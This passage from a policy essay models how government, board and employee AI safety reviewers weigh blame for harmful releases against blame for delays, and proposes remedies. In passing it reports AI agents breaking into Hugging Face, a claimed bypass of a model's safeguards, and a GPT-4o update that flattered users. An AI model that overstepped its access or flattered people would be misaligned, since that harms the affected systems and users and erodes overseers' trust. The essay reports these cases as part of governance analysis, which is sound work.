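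OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Some limits are reasonable, since the assessors will see trade secrets and unreleased models. But the rule on contacts matters a lot to an employee who disagrees with a safety decision and doesn't want management to know.

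## 2026: Whether AI safety reviewers would be too cautious or too deferential

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order requiring advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release, much as the FDA requires for drugs. The White House soon appeared to soften that position, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), but the remark had already revived an old argument. Writers who compare an AI reviewer to an FDA official expect excessive caution, while those who look at how AI companies work expect deference, and the two groups often have different reviewers in mind.

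### The argument from the FDA

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson opposed licences for AI in 2023, in R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. A later essay, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, makes the same case in reply to Hassett, centring on the FDA's blame asymmetry. It describes an "invisible graveyard" of patients who die waiting for treatments. Its examples include beta-blockers, the slow start of Covid testing, and the years in which the FDA stopped companies from telling customers what their genes implied for their health. Mistakes by an AI reviewer could do even more harm, because one late approval would delay uses in medicine, security and many other fields at once.

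Others made similar arguments that month. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, expected government vetting to add little security and significantly harm innovation and competition. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* called the plan both a government "veto" and a "pre-approval" scheme. If officials never acted on a company's application, a pre-approval rule would block the release, while a veto rule would allow it.

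The essay on the FDA contains no evidence about AI reviewers, so its argument is only as strong as its evidence about drugs. It compares the 10 to 15 years a drug takes to develop with the 10 to 15 months an AI model stays current. But most of those years are spent on laboratory work and trials, and the FDA's own target for a review is six to ten months. Still, even a six-month review would take up 40 to 60 percent of the time a model stays current. How much users would lose depends on how much better the new model is than the one they already have. The essay also leaves out the harmful drugs that the FDA kept off the market.

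In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson makes a different complaint about regulators. He expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and he cites the view that agencies lack the expertise to regulate new technologies and so turn to the industry for guidance. Such regulators would be deferential. Both complaints could be true if an agency were slow with small companies and lenient with large ones that can afford lawyers and know its staff.

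AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) gives a reason to want an approval rule even if reviewers are somewhat too cautious. Amy Kapczynski, who advised the project, has written that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Fines are a weaker incentive because rich technology companies budget for them every year. The threshold formula leaves out this benefit because it takes the evidence as given. But the evidence was expensive to produce, and Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the 1962 amendments roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug.

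### The argument from inside AI companies

The argument that reviewers would be too deferential starts with who employs them. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a federal agency that would approve AI models, lists reasons why developers can't be relied on to police themselves. Competition rewards a company for cutting back on safety work. Developers keep most of the gains from a successful model, while the harm from a disaster would fall mostly on other people. Investors want profits even from companies with a non-profit parent. The proposal cites OpenAI's hurried testing of GPT-4o as an example of pressure from a launch date.

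Developers also know much more about their models than outsiders do. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who studied the FDA as a model for AI oversight, argue in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* that approval before sale narrows this gap. A reviewer inside the company has better access but still depends on management for time, test results and notice that a new model exists.

Pay is a less straightforward reason to expect deference. Fox and Van Weelden's model suggests that an employee with shares in the company would veto too rarely, but shares also fall after a disaster. Suppose a reviewer owns $2 million of stock, which will gain 5 percent if a release goes well and lose half its value if the model does serious harm. The reviewer can expect to gain from the release only if the probability of harm is below 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 9 percent. This reviewer would be quite cautious, as long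 as the public could trace the harm to the company. Shares encourage deference mainly when the harm would fall on outsiders without lowering the stock price.

*Certified Safe* nevertheless recommends an approval rule, modelled on the FAA's certification of aircraft. A company would need the agency's permission before training a large model and again before releasing it. The proposal says that American commercial aviation has had two deaths since 2010, with over ten million flights a year. That count leaves out the two 737 MAX crashes, which happened on foreign airlines.

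An approval rule also requires a reviewer who knows what to look for. In their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied FDA deadlines, and Carson Ezell doubted that it was feasible for the government to require tests of AI models and block models based on the results. *Certified Safe* cites them on the difficulty of writing a complete list of safety requirements for AI, which it ranks among the main obstacles to its own plan.

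Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues returned to the problem in *Dark Speculation* (2025). A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, so the reviewer mostly has to estimate how often it will happen. For the most capable AI models, nobody can list all the harms whose probability should be estimated. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that people tend to infer future risks only from past ones.

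Uncertainty about a model's dangers could make a reviewer too deferential or too cautious. One reviewer may approve a model because it passed every test on the list, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update that flattered users. Another may refuse because nobody can prove a model safe against dangers nobody has described. Much may depend on whether a release needs approval or goes ahead unless someone vetoes it. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the FDA has not authorised any medical device that uses generative AI, possibly because it lacks the means to evaluate one. Under a veto rule, the same uncertainty could have let such devices through.

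### A government official, a board committee and an employee

A government official would be most like an FDA reviewer. The official's pay wouldn't depend on the release, and a disaster would bring hearings in Congress. With the opening section's invented figures of 9 units of blame for a harmful release and 1 for a wrongful delay, the official would approve a release only if the chance of harm were below 10 percent. But an official who held up an American model could also expect complaints from political superiors. After Hassett's remark, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, praised President Trump's record on innovation and promised not to empower bureaucracy.

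The closest thing to a government review so far came soon afterwards, when an executive order set up an evaluation of the most capable models. The Cato Institute described the evaluation in July 2026 as voluntary on paper. When Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them. Anthropic found the restriction so hard to apply that it shut the models down, and Fable stayed unavailable for weeks. The company said officials had earlier helped test the model and assured it the model was safe. Another private organisation had claimed to have found a way around Fable's safeguards.

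Officials might behave like this because they feared a harmful release much more than a delay, or because they had found a real danger. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the government gave its reasons orally and produced no report of an expert evaluation. The Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval of AI, but it thought the White House's informal process was in some ways worse, since the FDA has to tie its decisions to specific risks.

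A board committee probably falls between the official and the employee. Its members' names are public, and a director who ignored a warning would struggle to excuse it. But they learn about the models mostly from management, and if they meet in secret, as OpenAI's committee does, they will get no public credit for stopping a dangerous one. If they expect 6 units of blame for a harmful release and 3 for a wrongful delay, their threshold is 3 / 9, or 33 percent.

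An employee usually faces little public blame for a harmful release, since reporters and investigators have blamed AI companies and their leaders. Blame for delay is more personal, because colleagues have worked for months towards the launch and a manager may be waiting for the answer. If a harmful release brings 3 units of blame and a wrongful delay brings 6, the employee would block a release only when the chance of serious harm exceeded 6 / 9, or 67 percent, and so would approve some models that were more likely than not to do serious harm.

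Even this may be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that a reviewer who was right to object gets no blame. A blocked model never does harm, so colleagues may never learn that the objection was right. Suppose 5 of the 6 units are trouble that follows any objection, right or wrong. Objecting then always brings at least 5 units and approving never brings more than 3, so the employee never objects, however dangerous the model.

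After a public incident, the same employee might expect 12 units of blame for a harmful release and 3 for a wrongful delay. The threshold would then fall to 3 / 15, or 20 percent, slightly below the correct 25 percent. This change would come from greater public scrutiny, since the employee has learned nothing new about the next model.

| Who decides | Harmful release | Wrongful delay | Release threshold |
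|---|---|---|---|
| Society, using real losses | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| Government official | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Board committee | 6 | 3 | 33% |
| Employee | 3 | 6 | 67% |
| Employee after a public incident | 12 | 3 | 20% |

OpenAI's position changed in a similar way after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August 2026, it asked California to strengthen an AI safety law it had lobbied against the year before (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing. It said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

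Fear of blame is one explanation. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, offered another, that the extra rules would cost smaller competitors more than OpenAI. He also thought such protections might be needed as AI models advance. Whatever the motive, an employee who objected to a release that month probably had an easier time than one who objected in June.

### Ordinary harm and catastrophe

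All of these comparisons assume that a harmful release does three times as much harm to society as a wrongful delay. If it could do 99 times as much, the correct threshold would be 1 / (99 + 1), or 1 percent. The government official's threshold would still be 10 percent, because the official stands to lose the same job and reputation whether a product hurts a hundred people or a million.

Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe. Releasing it has an expected loss of 4.95 units, and blocking it has an expected loss of 0.95. The official expects 0.45 units of blame for approving it and 0.95 for blocking it, and so approves it. Yet the same official would block an ordinary product with a 20 percent chance of harm, even though society should accept that product. The same reviewer can therefore be too cautious about ordinary products and too lax about catastrophes.

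Blame probably grows somewhat with the size of a disaster. But to bring this official's threshold down to 1 percent, the blame for a harmful release would have to be 11 times as high. Shareholders' losses are also limited, because shares can't lose more than their whole value. If a catastrophe wiped out the $2 million in the earlier example, the shareholder's threshold would still be nearly 5 percent.

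The ratio of 99 to 1 is invented, but large disasters can produce ratios like it. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes a US Treasury exercise in which the estimated losses from an attack on nuclear power plants exceeded $240 billion. If delaying an AI model cost the public $2.4 billion, a disaster of that size would cost more than 100 times as much.

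Opponents of approval rules would dispute the other number in the ratio, the loss from delay. If delaying a model slows progress across the whole economy, that loss might be 33 units instead of 1, and the correct threshold would again be 25 percent. Much of the disagreement over AI approval is therefore about how much society loses from each error, and studies of reviewers can't settle that.

Statisticians face the same question when they design drug trials. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024) explains that rejecting a good drug may be the worse error when a disease is always fatal, but matters less for high blood pressure, which many drugs already treat. Trials for the two conditions therefore need different thresholds. One of the paper's referees asked how anyone should decide how much worse one error is than the other, which is also the hardest part of setting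 a threshold for AI.

*Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and his co-authors, suggests borrowing a method from terrorism insurance. Once a year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and most insurers that offer the cover must estimate what it would cost. The programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. A similar exercise for AI would give a reviewer a published figure to cite. But the insurers assume the attack has happened and estimate only the damage, while a release decision also requires an estimate of the probability of harm. The paper proposes that underwriters estimate that too, though they would have few past cases to check their estimates against.

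### Remedies

The most modest remedy is to require written reasons for both restricting and releasing a model. The Cato Institute wants public reasons for any restriction, and a chance to appeal. If only restrictions need reasons, as with the FDA's clinical holds, objecting takes more work than keeping quiet. Requiring reasons for releases too would remove the protection reviewers get from staying silent, as the opt-out button did in the experiment.

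The reasons for a release should also include its expected benefits, because the threshold depends on both benefits and risks. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model*, AI policy has focused on risk and has not done enough to check whether the systems work.

Written reasons do little good if management controls the file, as the dispute over Google's Bard showed. The FDA's advisory committees meet in public, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the agency the most accountable in its sample. AI companies could not publish everything, because some test results would help attackers, but they could give the full file to an outside body.

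Recording overrides is better supported by evidence. When FDA leaders overruled their reviewers on eteplirsen and Elevidys, critics mostly blamed the leader who had signed. A record protects a reviewer who has objected, but it does not make objecting easier. Even if the record doubled the blame for staying silent before a harmful release to 6 units, the employee who expects 5 units of trouble for any objection would object only if the probability of harm exceeded 6/7, or about 86 percent. Recorded overrides therefore seem most useful for reviewers who already feel free to say no, as many at the FDA do.

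Fixed review periods have the longest record, with mixed results. The FDA's target dates made its delays visible but may have led to some hasty approvals. Reviewers at AI companies have more often had too little time than too much, so a minimum period would help them more than a deadline, especially if it started only when they had the final version of the model. *Certified Safe* predicts that a government agency would have time for each review because few companies can afford to train the largest models, but warns that cheaper training could bring in more applications than the agency could handle.

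Protecting reviewers' jobs would make the biggest difference in the employee example. Without the 5 units of trouble, the employee expects 3 units of blame for a harmful release and 1 for a wrongful delay, which gives the correct threshold of 25 percent. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger federal protection for whistleblowers, but that mostly helps people who report wrongdoing. A reviewer who thinks a model is too risky needs a secure post. Kelsey had one, because Merrell could complain about her but could not dismiss her. The best statistical evidence that job security matters is Leaver's correlation between regulators' terms of office and their reviews of electricity rates.

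Protection can also make reviewers too cautious. If a protected employee expects 12 units of blame after a public incident and 1 for a wrongful delay, the employee would oppose a release whenever the chance of an incident exceeded 1/13, or about 8 percent. That is as cautious as critics fear FDA reviewers are. Companies should therefore expect protected reviewers to need some pressure against delay, such as a duty to explain it.

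Scoring forecasts could provide some of it. Before each release, the reviewer would write down the probability of serious harm, and someone would later compare it with what happened. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A reviewer who believes the probability is q but writes down s expects a score of

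q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s².

Lower scores are better, and the expected score is lowest when s equals q, so reviewers do best by reporting the risk they believe. A reviewer who thinks the risk is 20 percent expects a score of 0.16 for reporting 20 percent and about 0.18 for telling management it is 5 percent. The penalties that made Indian loan officers more careful had less effect when they came late, so scores would probably work best for harms that appear within weeks, such as the flattery in GPT-4o.

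Outcomes would be a poor way to judge reviewers on catastrophic risk. Suppose one reviewer puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent for each release and another puts it at 0.1 percent. The chance of seeing no catastrophe over 50 releases is about 61 percent if the first is right and 95 percent if the second is. Fifty releases without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence about which reviewer was right, although one would be at the correct threshold and the other far below it.

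Nobody finds out what a blocked model would have done, so a reviewer who refuses too much would never get a bad score for it. Releasing a model to a small group first, or in stages as OpenAI did with GPT-2, would supply some of the missing outcomes, but only for models that the reviewer allows to be released in this limited way.
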